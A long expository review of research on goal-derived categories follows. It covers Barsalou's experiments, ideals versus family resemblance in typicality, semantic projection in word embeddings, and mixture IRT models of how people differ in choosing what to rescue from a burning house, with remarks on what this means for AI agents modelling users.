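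Medin and colleagues concluded that similarity is "changeable and context dependent but systematically fixed in context". This seems right, and it means that goal-free tests measure something real. But if context fixes similarity, a result from one context needn't hold in another, which is a reason not to rely on these tests. The mechanism they describe also starts from the things being compared. Comparing a dog and a photo album might bring out that both belong to a family, but it wouldn't bring out that the house is burning.

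They also noted that the computational models of the time had no well-specified way to construct new features for a particular context or comparison. The weighted sum has no way to do this either. It assumes that every feature is available in advance and only needs a weight, but people may not think of a menu as "large enough to hide a face behind" until they want to hide. If goals create features as well as weight them, a test without a goal lacks some of the relevant features as well as their weights.

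### Ratings with and without the category's name

In *Context-independent and context-dependent information in concepts* (1982), Barsalou tested whether context changes similarity ratings. Participants rated how similar two items were, with or without the name of a category that included both. Naming the category raised the ratings for pairs from ad hoc categories but not for pairs from taxonomic ones. Medin and colleagues cite one of the ad hoc pairs, a snake and a raccoon, which people rated as much more similar in the context of pets than without it.

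Barsalou explained the difference by distinguishing two kinds of property. Some come to mind whenever a person thinks of the object, as "round" does for a basketball. Others come to mind only in a suitable context, as "floats" does when someone needs help in the water. Members of taxonomic categories mostly share properties of the first kind, so naming the category adds little. Members of ad hoc categories mostly share properties of the second kind, so naming the category gives weight, in the weighted sum, to properties that had little or none by default.

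A later study found that the effect depends on how people do the task. In *The Role of Situational Information in Conceptual Knowledge*, Anthony (2004) had 130 students each rate 30 pairs of items from 1 to 9. The pairs came from four taxonomic categories, such as fruit and furniture, and six ad hoc ones, such as things people take to a wedding and things dogs chase. Another 40 students had already rated how typical the items were, so Anthony could make pairs of two typical items, two atypical items, or one of each. Half the booklets gave the category's name above each pair. For each judgment, 87 of the participants also had to write down what they considered, while the other 43 only gave ratings.

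The mean ratings for the ad hoc pairs were:

| Ad hoc pair | Rating only, no name | Rating only, with name | Explained, no name | Explained, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both typical | 2.74 | 4.49 | 3.57 | 3.99 |
| Both atypical | 2.21 | 3.33 | 2.82 | 2.92 |
| One of each | 2.08 | 3.14 | 2.77 | 2.89 |

Barsalou's effect appeared among participants who only gave ratings, but the name made no reliable difference to ad hoc pairs among those who explained themselves. The thesis's abstract also limits the effect to relatively typical items, but the means don't really support this. The name raised ratings by 1.75 points for typical pairs and by more than a point for each of the other two types, and the interaction with typicality fell just short of significance (p = .061). A fairer summary is that the name raised ratings for all the ad hoc pairs when people answered quickly, and possibly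 raised them most for typical pairs.

For taxonomic pairs, giving the category name had no reliable effect on quick ratings and slightly lowered the ratings people explained. Anthony suggests that someone with time to think about an apple and an orange may find "fruit" too obvious and compare them as foods instead, which makes them seem more similar.

Even with the name, the ad hoc pairs scored lower than the taxonomic ones. For typical pairs that people rated quickly, the name narrowed the gap from 3.69 points to 2.20. People seem to keep some of their default weights even when they know the category, so the complete switch to (0, 0, 1) in the fire example is an idealisation. A partial shift can change ratings without changing a grouping. If the weight on irreplaceability rose from 1 to 3 and the weight on printed matter stayed at 4, the dog and the album would look more similar, but the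 dog would still be the odd one out.

Participants who had to give explanations had 90 seconds for each pair and took about 45 minutes in all, compared with about 10 minutes for those who only gave ratings, so it isn't clear whether the extra time or the need to explain removed the effect. Anthony suggests that people who had to explain themselves came up with their own contexts when they had no category name. This fits the rise in the ratings without a name, from 2.74 to 3.57 for typical pairs. If this is right, people may always judge in some context, even when the researcher doesn't know what it is.

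However, the context that people supplied was usually not the one the researcher had in mind. When participants weren't shown the category name, only 10% of their written explanations for ad hoc pairs mentioned the category and another 4% came close, while 61% of those for taxonomic pairs mentioned it. The results also varied among the ad hoc categories. Out of 129 explanations for each, 40 mentioned or came close to mentioning the wedding, 8 the things dogs chase, and none the things sold on the black market in Russia. Even participants who saw the name didn't always care about it. One wrote "So what if they are both at a wedding" when comparing rice and cake.

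That remark suggests another possible explanation of the higher ratings. Participants may assume that a researcher who prints a category name above two items wants them to use it, and rate the items higher to oblige. Anthony raises this possibility and also doubts that Barsalou's account covers every case. Confetti and a camera both turn up at weddings, but they don't seem to share a hidden property that a wedding brings out.

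People use links between things that occur in the same situation even without prompting. In experiments by Lin and Murphy that Anthony reviews, participants saw a target word and chose which of two other words went best with it to form a category. They chose the word linked to the target by a shared situation over the word for the same kind of thing 62% of the time. Judgments made without a goal can therefore pick up some groupings that come from familiar situations, though this is less likely for situations that few people have been in.

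The quick ratings are probably more relevant to a goal-free test, because online workers who earn ten cents for twenty triplets have little reason to spend 90 seconds on each comparison.

### When people know the goal but not the category

Both rating studies gave people the name of a category, which limits them as evidence about goals. Several of Anthony's categories, such as things you find in an attic, hardly involve a goal. The last experiment in Barsalou's 1983 paper is more direct evidence, because it described someone's goal and left participants to find the category.

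Before each set of items, half of the 24 students received a context, which was a short story about a person with a goal. In one story, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia, knows he will be dead within a week if he stays in Las Vegas, and starts thinking about alternatives. The four items that follow are moving to the remote reaches of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico and becoming a drunk in Detroit. The other students saw the same items without the story.

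From the judges' counts of how many distinct categories the students' labels named, Barsalou computed a measure of agreement:

$$A=\frac{(\text{number of labels}+1)-\text{number of distinct categories}}{\text{number of labels}}$$

The agreement score is 1 when every label names the same category. For the ad hoc sets, the story made the category easier to find, raising agreement from .59 to .90. It also raised the mean rating of how well the label fitted from 3.43 to 6.08 out of 7. Agreement on common categories was already .98 without a story.

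Students labelled 14% of the random sets after reading a story and 31% without one, so the stories did not simply make them more willing to see a category in anything. The goal seems to have helped them find the particular category that served it. With twelve students in each condition and only eight ad hoc sets, the exact figures could easily be different in another sample, but the difference in agreement is large.

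### Whether the third item already supplies a context

A defender of the odd-one-out task could object that the task does provide context. People judge how similar a dog and an album are in the presence of a third item, and that item varies widely over millions of triplets. Perhaps the test samples so many contexts that it covers goals as well.

The third item matters, and it can affect the choice without changing anyone's weights. If a mop, which has none of the three features, replaces the phone book, the dog and the album score 1 with the default weights and the other pairs score 0, so the mop is the odd one out. This is how a large set of triplets can reveal features with small default weights. But agent A, which never changes its weights, also gets this triplet right.

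A third item might also change the weights. Tversky argued for this with a study, described by Medin and colleagues, in which participants chose which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the options were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky thought Poland made people think of political systems, since Poland and Hungary were communist at the time, while Norway made them think of geography.

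More recent evidence suggests that such effects are usually small. Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated this kind of study in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, and FORRT's replication database lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *Features of similarity*. The average effect was 4.75%, but it fell to 0.41%, which was not statistically significant, once Evers and Lakens ruled out that a new option just takes choices from the option it most resembles. Norway could take choices from Sweden in this way without affecting how similar Sweden seems to Austria. This can't fully explain Tversky's result, because Hungary's share also rose by 24 points, but the third item probably changes people's criteria less than his example implies.

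Even if the third item had a large effect, the two agents would still tie. Suppose the default weights differ from one triplet to the next, so that the weight on feature $k$ is $w(T,k)$ for triplet $T$. An agent could learn all of these weights perfectly, match people on every triplet, and still use the same weights when the house is on fire. The third item adds variety to the goal-free judgments, but it doesn't supply a goal, so the goal has to be introduced separately.

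The items alone are also unlikely to suggest the goal. Barsalou's students saw four items, all from the same ad hoc category, and still disagreed about what the category was until they read the story. Triplets drawn at random offer much weaker hints. Suppose that 20 of the 1,854 THINGS objects are things a particular user would save from a fire. Only about one triplet in 3,000 would contain exactly two of them, and the people judging it would have no reason to think of a fire.

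Researchers can supply more context by adding a reference image. In the data that Born and colleagues used, participants saw a central image surrounded by eight others and picked the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each trial into triplets, each with the two chosen images and one unchosen image, and used the central image as the context. One triplet showed a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe, with a deer as the context. A model that ignored the context picked the dog as the odd one out, since the other two are vehicles. The context-sensitive model picked the canoe, which matched the human choice. Across the dataset, taking the context into account improved accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored it.

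This is good evidence that a single fixed set of weights misses part of how people judge similarity. But the context in these trials is another object for comparison, and Born and colleagues leave a person's internal goals to future work. If the central image were a burning house, people would probably pick a bonfire as one of the most similar images and would have no reason to pick the dog.

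## How ideals order the members of a goal-derived category

Someone leaving a burning house can carry only so much, so they have to rank the things worth saving as well as identify them. People agree on such rankings about as much as they agree on which birds or vegetables are the best examples. But similarity to other members explains much of the order in taxonomic categories and very little of it in goal-derived ones.

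### How far people agree on the best members

Barsalou first tested whether some members of an ad hoc category are better examples than others. In the first experiment of the 1983 paper, twelve students read eight short stories about people with goals. After each story, they saw a category name and six items, circled the items that belonged, and then ranked all six from best example to worst. For "ways to make friends", the items included joining a card-playing club, going back to school and getting convicted of murder.

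The rankings agreed at .87, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Much of that agreement came from the obvious non-members in every set, since nearly everyone will rank a card club above a murder conviction. Agreement was .54 among the clear members, which are harder to rank. An agent choosing for a user will mostly have to choose among clear members.

Barsalou had also included eight borderline items, such as moving from Las Vegas to Reno to escape the Mafia, and the students were split over whether five of them belonged. They still agreed on the rankings for these sets as much as they did for the others, so people can agree on how to rank items without agreeing on which ones belong to the category.

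The next experiments compared nine ad hoc categories with nine taxonomic ones. Twenty students wrote the first four members of each category that came to mind. Barsalou picked six answers for each category, ranging from common to rare. Twelve new students rated how typical these were, and another twelve ranked them.

| Measure | Taxonomic | Ad hoc |
|---|---|---|
| Different items among the 80 answers | 20.33 | 37.00 |
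| Students who named the most popular item | 84% | 56% |
| Agreement between people's typicality ratings | .50 | .56 |
| Agreement between people's typicality rankings | .57 | .54 |
| Correlation between an item's typicality ranking and how many students named it | .90 | .65 |

People named a much wider range of members for the ad hoc categories, but when they rated the same six items, they agreed about equally well on both kinds of category. The agreement of .56 estimates the correlation between two people's ratings, so one person's ratings account for about 31% of the variation in another's. Some of the rest will be inconsistency, but much of it could come from people having different ideals for the same goal. In *Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models*, Verheyen, Voorspoels and Storms (2023) set out to infer such ideals from people's choices.

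The bottom row of the table shows that when a category is ad hoc, the items people name first in free listing are a weaker guide to which ones they consider best. If a user lists four things to pack, an agent shouldn't assume that those are the four most important.

People agree on an order, but Barsalou's third experiment makes it unlikely that they have stored it in memory. Thirty-six students each studied 48 words in twelve groups of four. Some students saw groups from taxonomic categories, others saw groups from ad hoc categories, and the rest saw random groups. The taxonomic and ad hoc groups came with the name of the category. Students later recalled 58% of the words from taxonomic groups, 42% from ad hoc groups and 33% from random ones.

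On average, students remembered at least one word from 9.42 of the twelve taxonomic groups but from only 7.33 of the ad hoc groups, the same as for the random groups. A name like "can fall on your head" apparently didn't help them recall the group. It did help a little once they remembered a word from the group, as they then recalled an average of 2.72 of its four words, compared with 2.15 for random groups. Because people store so little about these categories, they seem to work out the order of the members when they need it.

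In 1983 Barsalou thought that people order the members of both kinds of category in the same way, by comparing each item with a concept of the category. The closer the match, the more typical the item seems. This would explain why some members seem more typical than others even when membership is clear-cut. For example, everything in the category "things that can float" floats, but a sailboat does so more often than a basketball.

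The similar levels of agreement fit this account, but they don't show what people compare the items with. A diet food could seem typical because it resembles other diet foods or because it has hardly any calories.

### What predicts typicality

Barsalou's 1985 paper, *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure in categories*, set these possibilities against each other in eighteen categories, half of them taxonomic and half goal-derived. Family resemblance was an item's average similarity to the other members:

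$$F(i)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(i,j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of items in the category and $s(i,j)$ is the rated similarity of two of them. The raters judged 3,319 pairs, about 184 per category, which is nearly all the possible pairs among twenty items. Barsalou also chose one ideal for each category and collected ratings of how each item measured up to it. Another measure, frequency of instantiation, was how often people thought an item came up as a member of the category.

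These measures overlap, since a food with few calories may also resemble other diet foods and appear often in diets. Barsalou therefore calculated partial correlations, which show how closely typicality follows each measure after controlling for the others.

In the goal-derived categories, family resemblance correlated with typicality at .38 by itself, but at only .05 with ideals and frequency held constant. With similar controls, ideals still correlated with typicality at .44 and frequency at .51. In the taxonomic categories, the controlled correlation for family resemblance was .71. Squaring the two controlled correlations for family resemblance gives the share of the remaining variation in typicality that it explains, which is about half in the taxonomic categories and a quarter of one percent in the goal-derived ones.

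The people who rated the pairs knew which category the items came from. As the ratings of snakes and raccoons as pets showed, naming an ad hoc category can make its members seem more alike, so one might expect similarity ratings made under the category's name to reveal the order as well. They didn't, and a small example shows why. Suppose the raters think about nothing but calories, and two foods seem more alike the closer their calorie counts are:

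| Food | Calories | Average difference from the other four | Place by family resemblance | Place by the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| celery stick | 5 | 56.25 | joint 4th | 1st |
| carrot | 30 | 37.5 | joint 2nd | 2nd |
| small orange | 50 | 32.5 | 1st | 3rd |
| boiled egg | 70 | 37.5 | joint 2nd | 4th |
| banana | 95 | 56.25 | joint 4th | 5th |

The orange has the highest family resemblance because it is in the middle. The celery and the banana tie for last, although the celery is the best of the five for a strict dieter and the banana is the worst. If most of the foods were bunched near the low end, the order by family resemblance would partly match the order by the ideal. This may be how a correlation like .38 can shrink to almost nothing once ideals are taken into account.

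Besides changing the weights on features, a goal has to determine which end of the scale is better. In the example, all the weight is already on calories, and ranking by similarity still doesn't put the celery first.

Only six people supplied the experiment's similarity ratings, and noise in those ratings would make family resemblance look less important than it is. Noise can't easily explain the whole difference, though, because family resemblance did well in the taxonomic categories. Barsalou chose the ideals intuitively and used only one for each category, which probably understates their role where people care about several things at once. In a fire, for example, a person may want to save things that are both precious and light enough to carry. The results also varied widely between categories, so the averages may be a poor guide to any particular one.

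Ideals also affected typicality in some taxonomic categories. For instance, more nutritious vegetables seemed more typical, though family resemblance mattered too. The two kinds of category therefore differ in how much ideals and family resemblance each count, and an agent can't assume that ideals are irrelevant just because a category has an everyday name.

Frequency, or how often people have met an item in that role, had a higher partial correlation with typicality than ideals did, but it may partly depend on ideals. People often use what works well, and celery probably comes up on diets because it has so few calories. Holding frequency constant would then remove part of the ideal's influence. Habit could also matter by itself, as when someone always packs the same jumper without considering whether it is the warmest. Correlations between averaged ratings can't separate these cases.

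### Whether ideals cause the order

The second experiment in the 1985 paper tried to find out what causes typicality. Participants learned about a set of invented people, described to some as physical education teachers and to others as "Q programmers". The first name suggests an ideal, since we expect a good PE teacher to be fit, but few people have any idea what would make an ideal Q programmer. The name affected which of the invented people seemed typical. Family resemblance computed from their descriptions can't explain the change, because the people were the same under both names. Barsalou took this as evidence that ideals cause typicality.

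However, besides suggesting an ideal, the name may remind participants of PE teachers they have known, who were presumably fitter than most people. A fit teacher would then seem typical because fitness is common among PE teachers.

Davis and Love (2008), in *How Goals Shape Category Acquisition*, avoided this problem by using categories that nobody could have seen before. In their study, 188 students learned to sort blue rectangles into four categories, which differed in the rectangle's height and the position of a small line along its base. The researchers controlled which categories each student had to tell apart. For example, some students chose only between categories that differed in height, and others only between categories that differed in the line's position.

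Afterwards the students adjusted a rectangle on the screen until it looked like the average member of each category. On the dimension they had needed for sorting, they placed the average 1.74 mm too far from the competing category, when the true averages were only 6 mm apart. On the other dimension they placed it 0.74 mm too close. Rectangles also seemed more typical the further they were from the competing category, and this effect was much stronger on the dimension the students had needed for sorting.

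Davis and Love explain this with a learning rule. Whenever an item from the wrong category seems to fit, the learner shifts their picture of the category away from it. Someone learning to tell diet foods from other foods would therefore come to picture diet foods as having fewer calories than they do on average.

This is good evidence that people's purpose in learning a category can change which members seem typical, even when the items stay the same. But the students had up to 200 practice trials, while someone whose house is on fire for the first time has had none, so repeated contrast can't be the usual source of the ideals in newly built categories.

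*Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?* (Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, 2019) describes how Kim and Murphy (2011) challenged the evidence for ideals. They suggested that adults may hear a request for "the best example" as a request for "the best one". In studies they ran with this concern in mind, adults robustly treated average members as the representative ones, even in goal-based categories.

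In experiments about animals, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes asked some participants to give a prize to the best cheetah and others to choose a cheetah for a book that would teach a visitor from another planet about cheetahs. Young children tended to choose the fastest cheetah for the book, and a preference for an average one emerged slowly with age.

The challenge is serious for Barsalou's early experiments. In the 1983 study, he asked students to rank items from the best example of the category to the worst, and the top of the rating scale meant one of the best examples. If students took "best" to mean best for the goal, their answers partly measured how well an item serves the goal rather than how well it represents the category.

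That confusion would be damaging for psychologists who want to know how the mind stores concepts, but it matters less for an agent that serves a user. A person who asks for help choosing foods for a diet wants foods that are good for the diet and is unlikely to care which are most representative. So even if Kim and Murphy are right about typicality, an agent still needs to know the ideal.

### An ideal as a direction in a similarity space

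A defender of goal-free tests could reasonably reply that people's ordinary similarity judgments may already contain the ideals. If those judgments place foods in a space, one direction in it may run from fattening foods to light ones. Family resemblance would miss this direction because it favours items near the middle, but ordering the foods along it would recover the information.

Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, put this to the test. They compared three models of typicality that all start from the same space, in which each item $i$ has a coordinate $x_{ik}$ on each dimension $k$. In the exemplar model, an item is typical if it is close to many other members:

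$$T_i=\sum_j e^{-d_{ij}},\qquad d_{ij}=c\sqrt{\sum_k w_k\,(x_{ik}-x_{jk})^2}$$

The distance between two members is $d_{ij}$, the weights $w_k$ set how much attention each dimension gets, and $c$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. This is a refined version of family resemblance. A prototype model works much the same way but measures the distance to a single point, the average of all the members.

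The ideal-dimension model uses a direction with coordinates $a_k$:

$$T_i=\frac{\sum_k x_{ik}\,a_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}}$$

The formula projects each item onto a line. The further an item lies in the ideal direction, the more typical it is, however far it is from the other items. For the five foods above, the ideal-dimension model ranks the celery first if the line points towards fewer calories, whereas the exemplar model ranks the orange first whatever weight it gives to calories.

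For eleven taxonomic categories, such as birds and kitchen utensils, Voorspoels and colleagues built the spaces from existing similarity ratings. For ten ad hoc categories, including things to rescue from a burning house and things to take to the beach, they collected new data:

1. Eighty people named members of each category, and the researchers chose 20 to 25 of them, from commonly to rarely named.
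2. Thirty people rated how good an example each member was.
3. Sixty people sorted the members into piles by whatever principle they thought fitting, and then split or merged the piles for a second sort.
4. The researchers counted how often two members ended up in the same pile and turned these counts into a space.

The study used sorting because members such as tissues and candy can seem irrelevant to each other, so they are awkward to rate in pairs. It compared the models by averaging each one's fit over all its possible settings, so that a model couldn't score best just by being flexible enough to fit anything.

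The exemplar model did best in eight of the nine taxonomic categories, and the ideal-dimension model did best in seven of the nine ad hoc ones. These results were much the same however many dimensions the space had. One of the ad hoc exceptions was weapons used for hunting, which Voorspoels and colleagues think may be too familiar a category to count as ad hoc. The other was things for baking an apple pie, where none of the models did well. Perhaps a recipe is more like a checklist, in which flour is no closer to an ideal than apples are.

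In five of the seven categories where the ideal-dimension model performed better, its best-fitting direction correlated above .6 with the typicality ratings. These correlations are inflated because the researchers chose the direction that fitted best. With 22 items placed at random, the best direction would typically correlate a little under .4 with the ratings in three dimensions and about .5 in six. The comparison between models is stronger evidence, since averaging over all settings removes most of the advantage of choosing the best direction.

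The defender of similarity is partly right. People sorted the items by whatever principle they liked, and the resulting similarity space contained a line that matched the order of members in many goal-derived categories better than closeness to other members did. A similarity space can therefore contain information about the ideal even when the best members have low family resemblance.

But the piles for the burning house contained only things that people had named as worth rescuing, so nobody had to separate members of the category, such as a photo album, from non-members, such as a phone book. A space built from objects in general would mostly reflect differences between animals, tools and food, and it might have no direction that orders the category's members, or only a weak one. Voorspoels and colleagues also found the direction by fitting it to people's typicality ratings, and someone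 who already had those ratings would have little need for the model to work out the order.

No number of similarities between the items can determine the direction. Multiplying every coordinate in the space by −1 preserves every distance and cosine between items but reverses their order along any fixed direction. A dieter and a hiker who wants to carry as much energy as possible could agree on how similar all foods are and still rank them in opposite orders.

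*The Cognitive Neuroscience of Stable and Flexible Semantic Typicality* describes a related difficulty for a well-known model of how the brain stores meanings. The model easily explains the advantage of items near the centre of a category, because they share many features with the other members. To explain ideals, it seems to need more help from "a homunculus operating outside the model", a little person who already knows what to look for.

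### Using words to find the direction

Words can replace some of that person's work. The word embeddings that researchers use to measure similarity include "small" and "large" as well as "mouse" and "elephant", and the line between two opposite words gives a direction and identifies which end is which. Reversing every coordinate also reverses the line, so the animals stay in the same order.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, tested this with GloVe, a set of embeddings that a program computes from which words tend to appear together in text. To make a line for size, they took three words for each end and averaged the nine differences between them:

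$$\mathbf{v}_{\text{size}}=\frac{1}{9}\sum_{h}\sum_{l}(\mathbf{h}-\mathbf{l}),\qquad \text{score}(i)=\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{v}_{\text{size}}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ runs over the embeddings of "large", "big" and "huge", and $\mathbf{l}$ over those of "small", "little" and "tiny". An item's score is the dot product of its embedding $\mathbf{x}_i$ with the line. Apart from the scale, this is the ideal-dimension model's formula, but the direction comes from words instead of typicality ratings.

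The method can separate judgments that a measure of overall similarity combines. For instance, dolphins and alligators are fairly similar in size but differ a lot in how dangerous they are. Grand and colleagues had about 25 people rate the members of a category on each feature, and analysed 52 category-feature pairs, such as animals and danger.

The median correlation between the scores and people's ratings was .47, or .61 after adjusting for how much people disagreed with one another. Correlations ranged from .94 for how male or female first names are to −.15 for how expensive cities are. In the median case, the scores put two items in the same order as people did 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of the work appeared in Nature Human Behaviour as *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features* (2022).

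Both ends of the line matter. The median correlation fell to .18 when Grand and colleagues used only the words for the high end, such as "large", and to zero when they used only the words for the low end. So if someone wants valuable things, we also need to know what "valuable" is opposed to. A line from "cheap" to "valuable" would probably rank a gold watch above a child's stuffed rabbit, while a line from "replaceable" to "irreplaceable" might rank the rabbit higher.

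Language models contain similar directions. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found that words' positions along lines such as kind to cruel correlate highly with human ratings. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found the same in models' hidden states, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, using 360 words and 32 scales.

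However, the lines are far from independent. In the 2025 work, the positions of words on many scales reduced to about three dimensions, as human ratings of words tend to do. In the 2026 work, pushing a word along one scale also changed how the model rated it on others, in proportion to the cosine between the scales. This could make ideals hard to read, since many goals call for one quality without another that usually accompanies it. A suitcase buyer with a bad back, for example, may want one that is sturdy but light. If sturdy things usually score as heavy, the lines for sturdiness and lightness will point in nearly opposite directions, and a suitcase that is both will be hard to place.

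None of these studies used scales chosen to serve a person's goal. Grand and colleagues asked how large or dangerous things are, not which would be best for some purpose. They also selected sensible features for each category in advance, partly by asking 50 people how likely they were to describe animals by size, sports by danger and so on. They then dropped four category-feature pairings, including the size of clothes, because people barely agreed with one another. With a goal such as escaping a fire, somebody must first work out that irreplaceability matters.

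A direction also only ranks things. It sets no cut-off like "reachable by train" in the trip from Glasgow, so a grand piano could top the list of things to save from a fire because it is so precious, even though nobody can carry it out.

Embeddings reflect how people in general write, so even a good line through the embedding space from "replaceable" to "irreplaceable" would give every household's blanket the same score.

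## How people differ in the categories they form for the same goal

Two people can both want to save what matters from a burning house, but one may take the photographs and letters while the other takes the phone and car keys. An agent that relies only on what people choose on average may plan for a mixture that neither of them would want.

People with the same stated goal can use different criteria. When choosing what to save from a house fire, one person might consider sentimental value and another usefulness the next morning. People can also share a criterion but set different standards, so that one saves anything precious and another saves only the most precious thing. A model of one user needs to capture both the criterion and the standard.

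### Goals that people bring with them

A person who states a goal already has other goals. In *Goal-Derived Categories*, Ratneshwar, Barsalou and colleagues (2001) studied how lasting personal goals, such as health, combine with goals that come from the situation, such as convenience. People rated how similar pairs of food products were, and both kinds of goal affected their ratings. When a goal was salient, they rated two foods as more similar if both served it and less similar if only one did. The decrease was largest when the two foods looked alike.

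Suppose two colleagues each ask an assistant for something quick to eat at their desks. A muesli bar and a chocolate bar are both quick and look similar, but if only one colleague cares about health, probably only the other will see the bars as alternatives. The evidence for this comes from similarity ratings, though, and as the ratings of wedding items showed, a shift in ratings doesn't always change which things a person groups together. People's selections are more direct evidence.

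### Inferring a criterion from what a person selects

Verheyen and colleagues looked for hidden groups of people with different criteria by asking 254 undergraduates to select the objects they thought belonged in each of ten ad hoc and goal-derived categories. The students chose from lists of 20 or 25 objects per category, which Voorspoels and colleagues had compiled. The instructions stressed that there were no right or wrong answers.

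If everyone had the same criterion, their selections would form a simple pattern. Suppose people rescue things only for their monetary value, and one person's minimum is $500 while another's is $1,000. The first person will save everything the second saves. If we ranked the objects by how many people chose them, each person would have taken everything above some point in the ranking. Someone who saves a stuffed animal and leaves the television doesn't fit this pattern, whatever their minimum is, which suggests that they have a different criterion.

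Real selections are less tidy, so Verheyen and colleagues used a mixture item response model, which deals in probabilities. Item response models come from the analysis of tests, where they relate a person's ability to the difficulty of each question. The mixture version allows for several groups of people who approach the questions differently. Here, the probability that person $i$ in group $g$ selects object $o$ is

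$$\Pr(Y_{io}=1\mid z_i=g)=\frac{e^{\alpha_g(\beta_{go}-\theta_i)}}{1+e^{\alpha_g(\beta_{go}-\theta_i)}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $Y_{io}$ is 1 if the person selects the object and 0 if they leave it.
- $z_i$ is the person's group, which nobody observes directly, and $\pi_g$ is the probability of belonging to group $g$.
- $\beta_{go}$ is the object's position on the group's own scale. The higher it is, the more likely the group's members are to select the object. Verheyen and colleagues interpret this scale as the group's ideal.
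- $\theta_i$ is the person's standard. Someone with a high standard selects few objects.
- $\mu_g$ is the average standard in the group.
- $\alpha_g$ is a positive number that sets how sharply the probability rises as an object passes the person's standard.

A person has a 50% chance of selecting an object exactly at their standard. People with different standards have different values of $\theta_i$, while a difference in criterion requires a separate set of $\beta$ values.

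The researchers estimated all of these together by Bayesian sampling, which starts from a prior distribution for each unknown and draws many plausible sets of values given the data. They gave each $\beta_{go}$ and $\mu_g$ a standard normal prior, and $\alpha_g$ the same prior restricted to positive values. Each $\theta_i$ had a normal prior centred on $\mu_g$ with variance 1, and the group probabilities had a Dirichlet prior with every parameter set to 0.5. They ran three chains of 10,000 samples with a burn-in of 4,000. They then assigned each student to their most probable group.

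The model doesn't determine the number of groups by itself. Verheyen and colleagues fitted versions with one to five groups and chose the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters:

$$\text{BIC}=-2\ln L+k\ln n,\qquad k=G(O+3)-1$$

$L$ is the likelihood of the selections under the fitted model, $n$ is the number of people, $G$ is the number of groups and $O$ is the number of objects. Each group has a $\beta$ for every object, plus its own $\alpha$, $\mu$ and $\pi$. The group probabilities add up to 1, so there is one fewer parameter to estimate.

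With 20 objects and 254 people, each extra group adds 23 parameters and a penalty of about 127 points. For the burning house, the criterion was 3,981 with one group, 3,790 with two and 3,882 with three. The second group improved the fit by about 318 points, well over the penalty, while a third improved it by only about 35.

### Two people and six objects

In the burning-house data, members of the larger group selected letters, pictures and heirlooms more often than members of the smaller group, who more often selected clothing, car keys and a mobile phone. The example below uses those six objects with invented $\beta$ values. It sets $\alpha$ to 1.5, a typical value in the study, and everyone's standard to 0, and it assumes that 70% of people belong to the keepsakes group.

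| Object | $\beta$, keepsakes group | $\beta$, necessities group | Ruth takes | Tom takes | Share of all people who take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pictures | 2 | 0 | yes | yes | 82% |
| heirlooms | 2 | −1 | yes | no | 72% |
| letters | 1 | −1 | yes | no | 63% |
| phone | 0 | 2 | no | yes | 64% |
| car keys | −1 | 2 | no | yes | 41% |
| clothing | −1 | 1 | no | no | 37% |

Ruth and Tom each take three things, and both take the pictures. To find out which group Tom probably belongs to, we compare how likely his whole selection is in each. The two groups have the same six $\beta$ values in a different order, so most of the terms cancel and only the objects he took matter:

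$$\frac{\Pr(\text{Tom's selection}\mid\text{necessities})}{\Pr(\text{Tom's selection}\mid\text{keepsakes})}=e^{1.5\,[(0+2+2)-(2+0-1)]}=e^{4.5}\approx 90$$

Before we see his selection, the odds are 7 to 3 that he belongs to the keepsakes group. Afterwards, they are about 39 to 1 that he belongs to the necessities group, a probability of 97%. Ruth's selection is about 36,000 times more likely in the keepsakes group than in the necessities group, so she almost certainly belongs to the keepsakes group.

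An agent could use this to predict whether Tom or Ruth would rescue an object it hasn't seen them choose or leave. Suppose a wallet has a $\beta$ of −1 for keepsakes and 2 for necessities. Its chance of rescue is 41% based on the population average, but 93% for Tom and 18% for Ruth.

Averaging also produces the wrong set. The three most popular objects are the pictures, the heirlooms and the phone, but neither Ruth nor Tom chose that set. Verheyen and colleagues warn that a criterion inferred from mixed selections may be one that nobody used.

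A third person who takes only the pictures and the heirlooms probably shares Ruth's criterion but has a higher standard. With $\theta=1$, the chance of taking the pictures falls from 95% to 82% and the chance of taking the letters from 82% to 50%, but the order of the objects stays the same.

The calculation is easy because the $\beta$ values are known and the objects separate the groups well. If both groups nearly always save their passports, seeing Tom save his reveals almost nothing about his criterion.

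### Where the students split

Six of the ten categories needed more than one group. Another 25 students had listed ideals for each category, and a further 216 had rated how far each object met them. To interpret the groups, Verheyen and colleagues checked which of these ratings predicted each group's $\beta$ values.

| Category | Groups | What predicted each group's selections |
|---|---|---|
| Things to rescue from a burning house | 2 | important and valuable; necessary |
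| Transport between Brussels and London | 2 | comfortable; fast |
| Things not to eat or drink on a diet | 2 | many calories; few calories |
| Weapons for hunting | 2 | easy to take along, light and not discreet; easy to take along |
| Things to put in your car | 2 | useful and not for safety; unclear |
| Wedding gifts | 3 | personal (middle-sized group); unclear for the other two |

The first two rows are the most convincing. Ideals explained 97% of the variation in $\beta$ for the larger burning-house group and 80% for the smaller one. For transport, the figures were 85% and 59%. These figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best predictors from a list and had only 20 objects to predict.

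The names of the ideals are also less exact than the numbers. The *Codebook accompanying Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models* lists nine ideals for the burning house, including "precious", "indispensable", "emotional value" and "monetary value". Ratings on such ideals overlap a good deal, and the procedure added an ideal only if it explained something the earlier ones had missed. So "valuable" needn't mean expensive, and the larger group's preference for letters and pictures suggests it often didn't.

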